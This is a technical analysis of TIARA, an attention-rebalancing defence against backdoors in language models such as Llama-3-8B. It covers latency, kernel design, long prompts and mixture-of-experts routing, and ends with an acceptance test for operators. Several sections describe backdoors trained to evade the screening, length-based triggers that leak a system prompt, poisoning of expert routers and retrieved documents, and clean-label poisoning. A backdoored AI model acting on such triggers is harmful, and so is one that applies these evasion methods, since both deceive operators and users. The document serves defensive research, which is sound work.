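The revised version modifies the first 50% to 75% of the layers (16 to 24 layers in Llama-3-8B). The lower limit of 50% matters a lot because the search doesn't reward stopping attacks. Fan and colleagues compared single layers with stacks that start at the first layer, but didn't include a band of middle layers. An operator could test such a band on a planted backdoor. Modifying layers 11 to 20 instead of 1 to 20 would halve the extra work.

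### Prefill, decode or both

The first version also tested the defence in each phase separately, with these results for Llama-3-8B under BadChain:

| Phase defended | ASR | Clean accuracy | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 81.8% | |
| Prefill only | 10.5% | 80.5% | 12.9% |
| Decode only | 88.5% | 78.5% | 34.5% |
| Both | 9.8% | 79.6% | 42.6% |

Starting the defence at decode is too late for most attacks, because the prompt's stored keys and values already carry the trigger's influence by then, and rewriting the rows of new tokens doesn't remove it. For the same reason, a server that reuses stored keys and values between requests should discard any it computed before the operator switched the defence on.

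Defending decode also adds more overhead than defending prefill, because the extra operations run again for every generated token. The detector also has less data to use, since each decode step produces only one row per head. Unless the software keeps earlier scores, the tail risk is just the score of that row.

Rebalancing attention during decode as well as prefill lowers ASR by a further 0.7 points, but also lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, this adds about 13,000 wrong answers for each extra attack stopped. Prefill alone is the better default, and the revised version uses it.

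The choice is less obvious for reasoning models. The first version gives these figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B under the same attack:

| Phase defended | ASR | Clean accuracy | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 88.6% | |
| Prefill only | 19.8% | 84.8% | 13.2% |
| Prefill and first 32 decode steps | 12.5% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| Prefill and all of decode | 11.2% | 75.4% | 43.5% |

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and each attends to the prompt through an unmodified attention row. A weakened trigger therefore has many more chances to cause the false step. Once the model has written that step, it builds on it as part of the solution. The first 32 steps account for most of the possible improvement, probably because the model settles on an approach early.

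These steps also lower clean accuracy by 3.2 points. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, they are worth adding only if a successful attack does more harm than about 4,400 wrong answers. The threshold is about 480 wrong answers for defending prefill alone, compared with no defence. Defending all of decode is hard to justify, since it lowers accuracy by another 6.2 points to reduce ASR by 1.3 points.

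### Why editing attention slows a model down

Eager attention computes all the rows of a head, stores them as a matrix, and then uses the matrix to sum the values. TIARA edits the matrix between the last two steps. Fused attention, the usual choice for a fast service, never stores this matrix. It works through the keys in small blocks and keeps only running totals for each row. Leaving out a rescaling step that prevents overflow, the totals for position *i* are:

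$$\ell_i = \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{i,j}}, \qquad O_i = \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{i,j}}\, v_j, \qquad o_i = \frac{O_i}{\ell_i}$$

An attention weight is $e^{s_{i,j}}/\ell_i$, and the software doesn't finish computing $\ell_i$ until the last block. By then it has already added up the values and discarded the scores, so there are no weights left to edit.

With 8,192 tokens, each head's attention matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million. At 2 bytes per entry, each matrix takes 128 MiB, so a layer with 32 heads needs 4 GiB. The software can delete these matrices before it starts the next layer, so modifying more layers adds delay but doesn't raise peak memory use.

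Fan and colleagues report that peak memory rises by 15.24 GiB at 8K input tokens, nearly four times the size of that matrix. The code presumably holds the scores, the original attention weights and the corrected ones at the same time, perhaps partly at higher precision. The increase is about as large as Llama-3-8B's parameters. The matrix grows with the square of the prompt length, so one layer would need 64 GiB at 32K tokens, which is most of an 80 GB GPU. An operator would then have to process the rows in batches.

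Other methods that edit stored attention have the same problem. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured PASTA, which rescales attention weights to make a model focus on highlighted parts of a prompt. On Qwen3-8B, PASTA raised the time per sample from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and used 23.12 GB more memory with ten prompts at a time. The paper's own method, SEKA, changes the keys of the highlighted tokens before attention starts. It works with fused attention and adds about 0.03 seconds.

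TIARA can't simply edit keys as SEKA does, because a changed key affects every row that attends to it, whereas TIARA corrects some rows strongly and leaves others almost alone. Using SEKA also requires knowing which tokens to highlight, and the operator of a backdoored model doesn't know where the trigger is.

### How the workload changes the delay

In the revised version, TIARA makes Llama-3-8B 12.9% slower than the same model with eager attention and 23.3% slower than the model with fused attention. An operator who already uses fused attention would therefore see a slowdown of about 23.3%. The two figures imply that eager attention is itself about 9% slower than fused attention (1.233/1.129 ≈ 1.09), and TIARA's own operations account for the rest of the slowdown.

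The time to first token rises by 196.5%, so users wait almost three times as long before the answer starts. After that, the model writes at nearly its normal speed, with a change of less than 1%. Almost all the delay therefore comes from prefill, and the overall overhead depends on the share *f* of the undefended time that prefill takes:

$$\text{overhead} \approx 1.965\, f$$

An overhead of 12.9% implies that *f* is 6.6%, and an overhead of 23.3% implies that it is 11.9%. Prefill took only about 7% to 12% of the time in this test, which used 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens. The table covers different answer lengths with the prompt fixed at 512 tokens. Its figures use the eager baseline and rest on the assumption that every token after the first takes equally long.

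| Answer length | Prefill's share of the time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100% | 197% |
| 10 tokens | 50% | 98% |
| 128 tokens | 6.6% | 12.9% |
| 1,280 tokens | 0.7% | 1.4% |

A service that classifies messages with one-word answers would take about three times as long per request. When a model writes more than a thousand tokens, users would notice a slower start but little other difference.

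Longer prompts also raise the overhead. Fan and colleagues measured 7.8% with 128 input tokens and 40.3% with 8K. The overhead is highest for a service that reads long documents and gives short answers, since almost all of its time goes to prefill.

The overhead is also larger for busy services. Throughput, the amount of work done per second, falls by 11.4% with one request at a time and by 22.6% with eight, which is equivalent to 12.9% and 29% more time per request. The overhead probably grows because eight requests can share each decode step with little extra time, while every prompt still needs its own prefill, which then takes up a larger share of the total. An operator running batches of eight would need about 29% more hardware to serve the same traffic, and many services use larger batches.

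### Delay compared with other defences

The revised version gives these latencies for the no-update defences:

| Defence | Added latency | Main source of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| TIARA | 12.9% over eager, 23.3% over fused | Edits the attention matrix during prefill |
| FABE | 35.4% | Rewrites the prompt |
| Demonstrations | 65.2% | Adds examples to the prompt |
| ONION | 120% | Scores the prompt again without each word |
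| X-GRAAD | 225% | Drafts 32 tokens, computes gradients, then answers again |
| LLMBD | over 400% | Paraphrases the prompt and answers several times |

Fan and colleagues mark only TIARA's 12.9% as relative to eager attention. The other figures are presumably relative to the ordinary undefended model. ONION, Demonstrations and LLMBD don't need the attention matrix and can run with fused attention, so 23.3% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. TIARA is still the fastest of the six on this workload.

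Attention rebalancing may have a much smaller lead over Demonstrations in practice. If an operator puts the same examples before every prompt, the server can compute their keys and values once and reuse them for all requests. Mo and colleagues found that random examples work better than ones chosen to resemble the user's prompt, so a fixed set may lose little protection. The examples would still take up memory, and each new token would still attend to them, but most of the extra prefill work would disappear. LLMBD's delay would also shrink if the operator ran the paraphrases in parallel, but it would still need the same computation.

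Repairing the weights adds no delay when the model is in service. In the first version, the three repair methods took 0.8 to 4.2 hours and used 24.5 to 32.4 GB of memory. On a continuously busy processor, TIARA's 12.9% overhead from the same version adds up to the repair time within about 6 to 33 hours. An operator who has trusted data and permission to change the model would therefore save computing time by repairing it, often within a day.

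### What attention kernels allow in 2026

A fused kernel (a program that runs on the graphics processor) for TIARA would need two stages. The head gate depends on the highest row scores in the whole prompt and on all the other heads in the layer, so the kernel can't correct any row until it has scored every row. Fan and colleagues propose such a kernel but have not built it. Other recent work suggests that both stages are feasible.

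The first stage has to score the rows without storing them. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) shows how to compute a row's entropy from running totals. For TIARA, the totals would cover only the content positions:

$$F_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}_i} e^{s_{i,j}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}_i} s_{i,j}\, e^{s_{i,j}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{F_i}{\ell_i}, \qquad H_i = \log F_i - \frac{G_i}{F_i}$$

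In the first example, the row for "door" had scores of 1, 0 and 2 for its three words. This gives *F* = 11.1 and *G* = 17.5, so the entropy is 2.41 − 1.58 = 0.83 and the concentration score is log 3 − 0.83 = 0.27. The kernel needs only two extra numbers per row to compute the content mass and the score.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) presents kernels that collect such statistics to detect answers that the supplied text doesn't support. Entropy and the attention mass on a set of positions are among the statistics with the least overhead, because the kernel can collect them during the normal fused pass. Collecting the full set, which includes statistics with more overhead, adds 16% to the time Qwen3-8B takes to process 2K tokens and 1.4% at 35K. For one sample of 7.2K tokens, 785 of them in the response, the new kernels added 53 milliseconds and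 23 MiB of memory, compared with 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB for computing the statistics from stored matrices.

Volodichev and colleagues compute statistics only for the rows of the response. This added 1% to 30% to the time taken by a single attention layer, and the increase was generally larger when the response made up more of the text. They say their code isn't yet ready for production. TIARA would add more overhead because it needs statistics for every row of the prompt.

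The second stage computes attention again with the corrected weights. It doesn't need the matrix either, because the rebuilt row splits into two parts:

$$\hat{o}_i = \rho_i\, A_{\text{content}} + (1-\rho_i)\, A_{\text{structural}}$$

Here $A_{\text{content}}$ is ordinary attention over the content positions alone, with the scores multiplied by $\omega_c$, and $A_{\text{structural}}$ is ordinary attention over the structural positions alone. The formula gives the same output as editing the matrix, apart from rounding, and a fused kernel can compute both parts. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) uses a related idea for a different change to attention, showing that rescaling the weights after the softmax is equivalent to adding a bias to the scores before it. All its experiments also used unfused attention, so its fused version is still a proposal.

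An operator could write the second stage with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that turns a short function into a fused kernel. The function can only change or mask scores before the softmax, and *Flashlight* (2025) notes that FlexAttention doesn't support variants outside this pattern. The first stage has to return the entropy of each row, so it would need a custom kernel.

PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* describes a new version of the tool that runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the older one on heavy workloads. The new version requires Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell processors, so it wouldn't help on the A100 that Fan and colleagues used. It compiles any fixed number in the function into the kernel and has to recompile when that number changes. TIARA's strengths differ for every prompt, so the function would have to read them from memory. Looking up whether each key is a content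 position may slow the kernel further, since reading extra data for each key can stall it, according to PyTorch.

A fused kernel could greatly reduce the delay for short prompts. With 512 tokens, attention arithmetic is less than 2% of Llama-3-8B's work during prefill, so doing it twice should barely affect the time to first token. Most of the current delay probably comes from moving matrices in and out of memory and starting many small operations, and a fused kernel would avoid much of both.

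The saving may be smaller for long prompts on the newest hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that matrix multiplication on Blackwell processors has become so fast that the softmax exponentials and the memory traffic around them now limit the speed of attention. The second stage would have to recompute all those exponentials.

### Layers without attention rows

Some models replace softmax attention in part of their layers with linear attention, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. *VFA* (2026) describes the basic idea, which is to replace the softmax with a form that lets the model do the calculation in a different order. In a simple version, a function $\phi$ transforms the queries and keys, and $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ takes the place of $e^{s}$:

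$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top} \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)\, v_j^{\top}}{\phi(q_i)^{\top} \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)}$$

Neither sum contains the query, so the layer can keep both as running totals and never has to calculate how much attention one position gives to another. Such a layer therefore has no row of attention weights for TIARA to score or rewrite. An operator could calculate the implied weights for every pair of positions, but this would lose the efficiency of linear attention. Some forms of linear attention also produce weights that are negative or don't sum to one, and TIARA's entropy and power calculations don't work on those weights.

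In a model that mixes softmax and linear attention layers, TIARA can act only on the softmax layers, and the trigger's influence could still pass through the others. The paper's first version may have tested such a model. It reports an average attack success rate of 11.4% for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, described only as a sparse mixture-of-experts model. If this was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, three of every four layers use linear attention, and correcting the remaining quarter was enough to stop most of the attacks.

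Linear attention is most attractive for models that write long answers. *The Kernel Reality Check* (2026) compared it with a fused softmax kernel on GPT-2 models. The fused kernel was faster and used less memory in training, but after the models had generated 16,000 tokens, one linear method used 5.0 to 5.8 times less memory. Reasoning models write long answers, so their developers have a strong reason to adopt linear attention, and TIARA already stops the fewest attacks on these models. An operator can check the model's configuration file to see which layers use softmax attention, and should plant the test backdoor in a model with the same mix.

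## Testing the limits: informed attackers, long prompts and backdoors outside attention

TIARA can fail even when every layer uses softmax attention. This may happen if the attacker trained the backdoor to avoid detection, if the prompt is very long, or if the planted behaviour sits in a part of the model that attention barely affects. Fan and colleagues tested all three cases, but each on only one model. They did not test code, retrieved documents or any language other than English.

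### Attackers who know about the defence

Most published results for TIARA come from backdoors that were not designed to evade it. Fan and colleagues also used knowledge of the screening to train BadChain backdoors, with two approaches at different strengths. In tests on Llama-3-8B with GSM8K problems, more of these attacks survived than with ordinary BadChain backdoors.

| Backdoor | ASR, undefended | ASR, TIARA | Share of attacks stopped | Clean accuracy, undefended |
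|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BadChain | 98.4% | 10.5% | 89% | 81.7% |
| Approach A, mild | 94.2% | 15.3% | 84% | 79.5% |
| Approach A, strong | 68.9% | 62.4% | 9% | 71.6% |
| Approach B, mild | 94.3% | 26.6% | 72% | 79.5% |
| Approach B, medium | 88.5% | 42.8% | 52% | 76.3% |
| Approach B, strong | 76.2% | 56.0% | 27% | 72.9% |

Fan and colleagues reply that evasion has drawbacks for the attacker. The strongest backdoors work less often on an undefended model, and they lower its clean accuracy to about 72%, which makes the tampering easier to notice.

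The loss of effect matters little to an attacker whose target uses TIARA, because the strong form of approach A raises the success rate against that target from 10.5% to 62.4%. An attacker who uploads one model for many operators does have to weigh the loss. On these figures, though, the strong form succeeds more often overall once about 36% of the operators use TIARA, so the reply gets weaker as more operators adopt the defence.

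How much stealth the attacker loses depends on what the operator can compare the model with. A ten-point drop in accuracy is obvious if the model is supposed to be plain Llama-3-8B, whose scores are public, but much less obvious if somebody has tuned the model for another purpose. The mild backdoors lower accuracy by only 2.2 points, or about 29 of 1,319 problems, which an operator could easily attribute to ordinary tuning. Yet the mild form of approach B makes attacks on a defended model two and a half times as successful.

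Fan and colleagues also conclude that some protection remains as long as the attacker keeps the model useful. They tested five evasive backdoors of one family, on one model and one task, which isn't enough evidence for that conclusion. A more skilful attacker may find a way to evade the screening with less damage to the model. The damage seen here could also be specific to this test, because BadChain interferes with mathematical reasoning and GSM8K measures the same ability. A backdoor that changes the tone of a conversation might evade the screening with little effect on mathematics.

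Experience with other defences gives reason to doubt that rebalancing attention would stop an informed attacker. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none withstood strong attacks tailored to its design. Attention-based defences also rely on a side effect of the attack, which attackers may be able to reduce. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, built a filter that removes retrieved passages with unusually high attention. Attacks that ignored the filter left clear traces, but those optimised against it succeeded in up to 35% of cases.

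Better detection would not solve the whole problem. For 21.4% of prompts, all of TIARA's scores stayed low enough to count as evasion. For 12.0% of prompts, the attack evaded the screening and worked both with and without the defence. These figures appear to be for the mild form of approach B, which had an ASR of 26.6% under TIARA. If so, more than half of the attacks that succeeded under TIARA did not fully evade the screening, but rewriting the attention rows still failed to stop them.

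The operator has one advantage over the defenders in the study by Nasr and colleagues, because an attacker has to finish the backdoored model before the operator chooses a defence and can change only the prompts afterwards. The operator can therefore add a defence that doesn't depend on attention, such as Demonstrations, although nobody has published a test of it combined with attention rebalancing. Monitoring tail risk helps little because an evasive backdoor lowers it. Unexplained weakness on clean tasks is a more useful warning sign.

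### Long prompts

With prompts of 32,000 tokens, TIARA lowers ASR from 96.7% to 18.4%, so it still stops most attacks. The damage to clean answers grows more. Fan and colleagues ran the same clean problems with and without the defence at both lengths:

| Prompt length | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, TIARA | Cost of the defence | Rows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 82.0% | 80.7% | 1.3 points | 0.55% |
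| 32K tokens | 76.8% | 71.2% | 5.6 points | 6.20% |

Accuracy under TIARA is 9.5 points lower on the longer prompts than on the shorter ones. The model loses 5.2 of those points even without a defence, because it handles long prompts less well. The other 4.3 points are lost because the defence does more harm on the longer prompts. The first version reported accuracy only with the defence, so readers could not separate the two effects.

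The share of attention rows that TIARA wrongly flags is 11 times as large in a 32K-token prompt as in a 512-token prompt, partly because longer prompts allow higher concentration scores. The longer prompt also has about 64 times as many rows, so TIARA rewrites roughly 700 times as many harmless rows.

Long prompts can also lead healthy heads to concentrate their attention more. When a model copies a name or number from far back in its context, a few retrieval heads put much of their attention on that one word. *DySCO* (2026) reports that these make up under 5% of all heads, which would be at most 51 in Llama-3-8B. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites evidence that disabling them makes answers about long texts much less accurate, while disabling other heads does not. In TIARA, a retrieval head focused on the right word is hard to distinguish from a head focused on a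 trigger. This can explain only part of the loss, because researchers identify retrieval heads by what they do while the model generates text, and TIARA acts only while the model processes the prompt.

An operator would see answers that miss or confuse details from a long document. If one request in 10,000 contains a trigger, the defence breaks even only if an attack does as much harm as about 150 wrong answers at 512 tokens, or about 715 at 32K. Setting a separate threshold for each range of prompt lengths, using clean prompts of that length, should reduce the false positives. It would probably also let through more attacks, and the 18.4% that already get through is a high rate.

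Switching TIARA off above a certain length would be simpler and would avoid the heavy memory use, but prompt length can itself be the trigger, as Wen and colleagues showed in *MetaBackdoor*. In one example, the model reveals its confidential system prompt once the input passes a set length. They also built backdoors that need both a particular text and a particular length, which an operator who tested only short prompts would miss. Nobody has tested TIARA against either kind, and a trigger based only on length has no trigger word for a head to concentrate on.

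The 32K test covers only one kind of long prompt, in which harmless background text comes before the problem. Performance could drop more on a contract or a set of reports, where the answer depends on details scattered through the text.

### Backdoors in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes how a learned router sends each token to a few of them. This lets a large model run with less compute, but it also gives an attacker another place to hide a backdoor.

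Fan and colleagues tested TIARA against a backdoor in Qwen3-30B-A3B in which the router sends the trigger to one expert, which holds the planted behaviour. TIARA lowered the attack success rate only from 97.8% to 64.2%.

The router chooses experts from the vector at the trigger's position. That vector starts as the trigger word's embedding, and each layer's attention only adds to it. TIARA changes what attention adds but not the embedding, so the router can usually still detect the trigger. Fan and colleagues attribute the partial success to the roughly one third of attacks in which the changed vector leads the router to pick a different expert.

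Once the malicious expert has run, its output is part of the vector at the trigger's position, and attention can carry it to later positions. TIARA could weaken the attack at that stage too, but it often increases attention to the trigger. Dense models may have a similar weakness, since their MLPs can store most of a backdoor.

Defences that act on the router are an obvious supplement to attention rebalancing. *BadMoE* (2025) examines an attack that uses experts the task rarely needs, and tests a defence that redirects tokens away from such experts without changing any weights. The defence worked better on OLMoE than on Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, so each redirection affects a larger share of its computation. The defence needs statistics on how the model routes clean inputs.

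Detecting the attack from the router is harder. On Mixtral, statistics about which experts the router chose detected it barely better than chance, and the size of the experts' outputs was more informative. If the original developer publishes the weights, an operator who wants the unmodified model can compare checksums instead. This reveals tampering wherever the backdoor is, but it can't detect poison in the developer's own training data.

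### Backdoors that use ordinary features

The expert attack shows that a backdoor's location matters. How the attacker poisoned the training data also matters. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to an example and changes its label to the target. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label stays correct and the poison is harder to spot.

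Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared four defences on both kinds. These are averages for Llama-3.1-8B over three datasets and three triggers:

| Defence | ASR, dirty-label | ASR, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | about 90% |
| CROW | 15.6% | about 91% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

BEEAR and CROW stopped attacks about as well as TIARA in Fan and colleagues' comparison, but they fail almost completely against clean-label attacks. TIARA's results in that comparison therefore don't show that it would stop a clean-label backdoor.

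To explain the difference, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared a clean model with a poisoned one, each on clean and triggered inputs. Let *g* be how strongly a model prefers the attacker's label to the correct one, with subscripts for the model (C for clean, P for poisoned) and then the input (C for clean, T for triggered). The interaction is the part of the change that needs both the poison and the trigger:

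$$I = (g_{PT} - g_{PC}) - (g_{CT} - g_{CC})$$

For a dirty-label backdoor with a phrase trigger in Gemma-2-9B, the total change was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone contributed almost nothing, and their interaction contributed 18.2.

They then looked for the features behind such changes. One feature had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model read a triggered input, and 0.4 to 0.5 in the other three conditions. Features of this type were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, making up 47.0% of the features that mattered most. Another feature had an activation of 27.6 when the clean model read clean text, which rose to 52.9 when the backdoor was active. Features of this second type, which the model also uses on clean text, were the largest group in all 27 clean-label settings, at 45.9%.

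A defence that looks for something abnormal should find the first pattern much more easily than the second. TIARA is such a defence, and the attacks used to test it are closer to dirty-label attacks because they pair the trigger with a changed answer. It may therefore miss clean-label backdoors, just as it may miss the Gaperon triggers that work through ordinary language heads. This is a prediction, because Zeng and colleagues did not measure attention and most of their tests involve choosing between labels. An operator can test the prediction by planting a clean-label backdoor and measuring tail risk.

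They also tried a no-update defence that resets suspicious features to their values in a reference model. With the public base model as the reference, ASR fell below 29% in every setting, and with a clean tuned model it was at most 15.4%. An operator who had a clean tuned model would use it directly, so the 29% figure is the relevant one. Even that may be optimistic, because the method picks features whose average activation on incoming inputs differs from their average on clean ones. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a feature that jumps from 0.4 to 14.1 on that input raises its average by only 0.0014, which the operator could not distinguish from noise.

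### Code, other languages and retrieved documents

TIARA's content mask treats punctuation as structure, which is reasonable for English prose but could cause errors in code, where `[-1]` means the last item in a list and `[1]` means the second. If a token holds only the bracket and the minus sign, TIARA ignores it when scoring a row and reduces its attention when the row is flagged. At the illustrative settings used earlier, that token would lose two thirds of its attention, and the digit after it would usually gain some. The model could then write plausible code that selects the wrong item.

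Operators should also check how their software defines punctuation. The Unicode standard classes "=" and "+" as symbols, while Python's built-in list of punctuation includes both. Two implementations of the same rule could therefore treat the same line of code differently.

Tokenizers often split words into more pieces in languages that are rare in their training data. The same message then has more content positions, which raises the maximum score. Attention heads that join the pieces of a word may also concentrate on its earlier pieces, which TIARA would count as suspicious. Both effects would cause more false positives in the languages where the model is usually already weakest.

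*When Context Bites* (2026) finds that models normally spread attention over the relevant retrieved documents, but concentrate it on a few when an attacker has poisoned them. TIARA might weaken such attacks, even though no backdoor is involved. However, attention should also concentrate on one document when only that document contains the answer. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that at least two clean passages support the correct answer and that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned. A company's internal search often returns a single passage with the right figure, and flattening attention there would take emphasis away from the passage the user needs.

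The attention filters in these two papers also measure how the answer attends to the documents, while TIARA measures attention within the prompt, so the papers' results don't apply directly to TIARA. For all three kinds of input, the operator should calibrate TIARA on prompts from the actual service.

### An acceptance test

The operator needs clean prompts with checkable answers, sorted by length and by type (prose, code, each language, and prompts with retrieved documents). The operator also needs copies of the model with harmless planted backdoors. One backdoor should have a rare word as its trigger, one should have a topic or style, and one should be planted by clean-label poisoning. For a mixture-of-experts model, another should change only the experts.

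| Measurement | Inputs | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|
| Output with strength set to zero | Any 100 prompts | It differs from the undefended output by more than rounding |
| Clean accuracy without a defence | A benchmark with a published score for the original model | It is several points too low and nobody can explain why |
| ASR with and without TIARA | 200 triggered prompts for each planted backdoor | It stays above 25% for any backdoor, or Demonstrations do clearly better |
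| Correct answers to triggered prompts | The same prompts | They are much rarer than on clean prompts |
| Clean-task degradation | 1,000 clean prompts of each length and type | It exceeds the limit below |
| Latency and peak memory | The longest prompts, at the usual batch size | The service misses its response times or runs out of memory |

The 25% limit is a judgement based on the highest published ASR under TIARA for an ordinary backdoor with a short prompt, which is 23.1%, in the first version. A higher figure suggests a fault in the code or a kind of backdoor that TIARA doesn't handle. With 200 triggered prompts, the measured ASR is accurate to about six percentage points.

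The limit on clean-task degradation follows from the break-even formula. If the operator would accept *K* wrong answers to stop one attack, and a small share *r* of requests contains a trigger, the largest acceptable loss is

$$d_{\max} \approx K\, r\, (\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}})$$

For *K* = 500 and one trigger in 10,000 requests, the results for Llama-3-8B give a loss limit of 4.4 points at 512 tokens and 3.9 points at 32K. The measured losses were 1.3 and 5.6 points, so the model passes at 512 tokens but fails at 32K. A sample of 1,000 prompts measures the loss to within about two points, so a result within that margin of the limit needs more prompts.

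The planted backdoors are not designed to evade TIARA, so the measured ASR is a best case for the defender. If only one type of input fails, the operator can switch TIARA off for that type and protect it with Demonstrations or a detector. The operator should repeat the test after changing the model, the chat format or the attention code, because each change can shift the scores while the thresholds stay the same.
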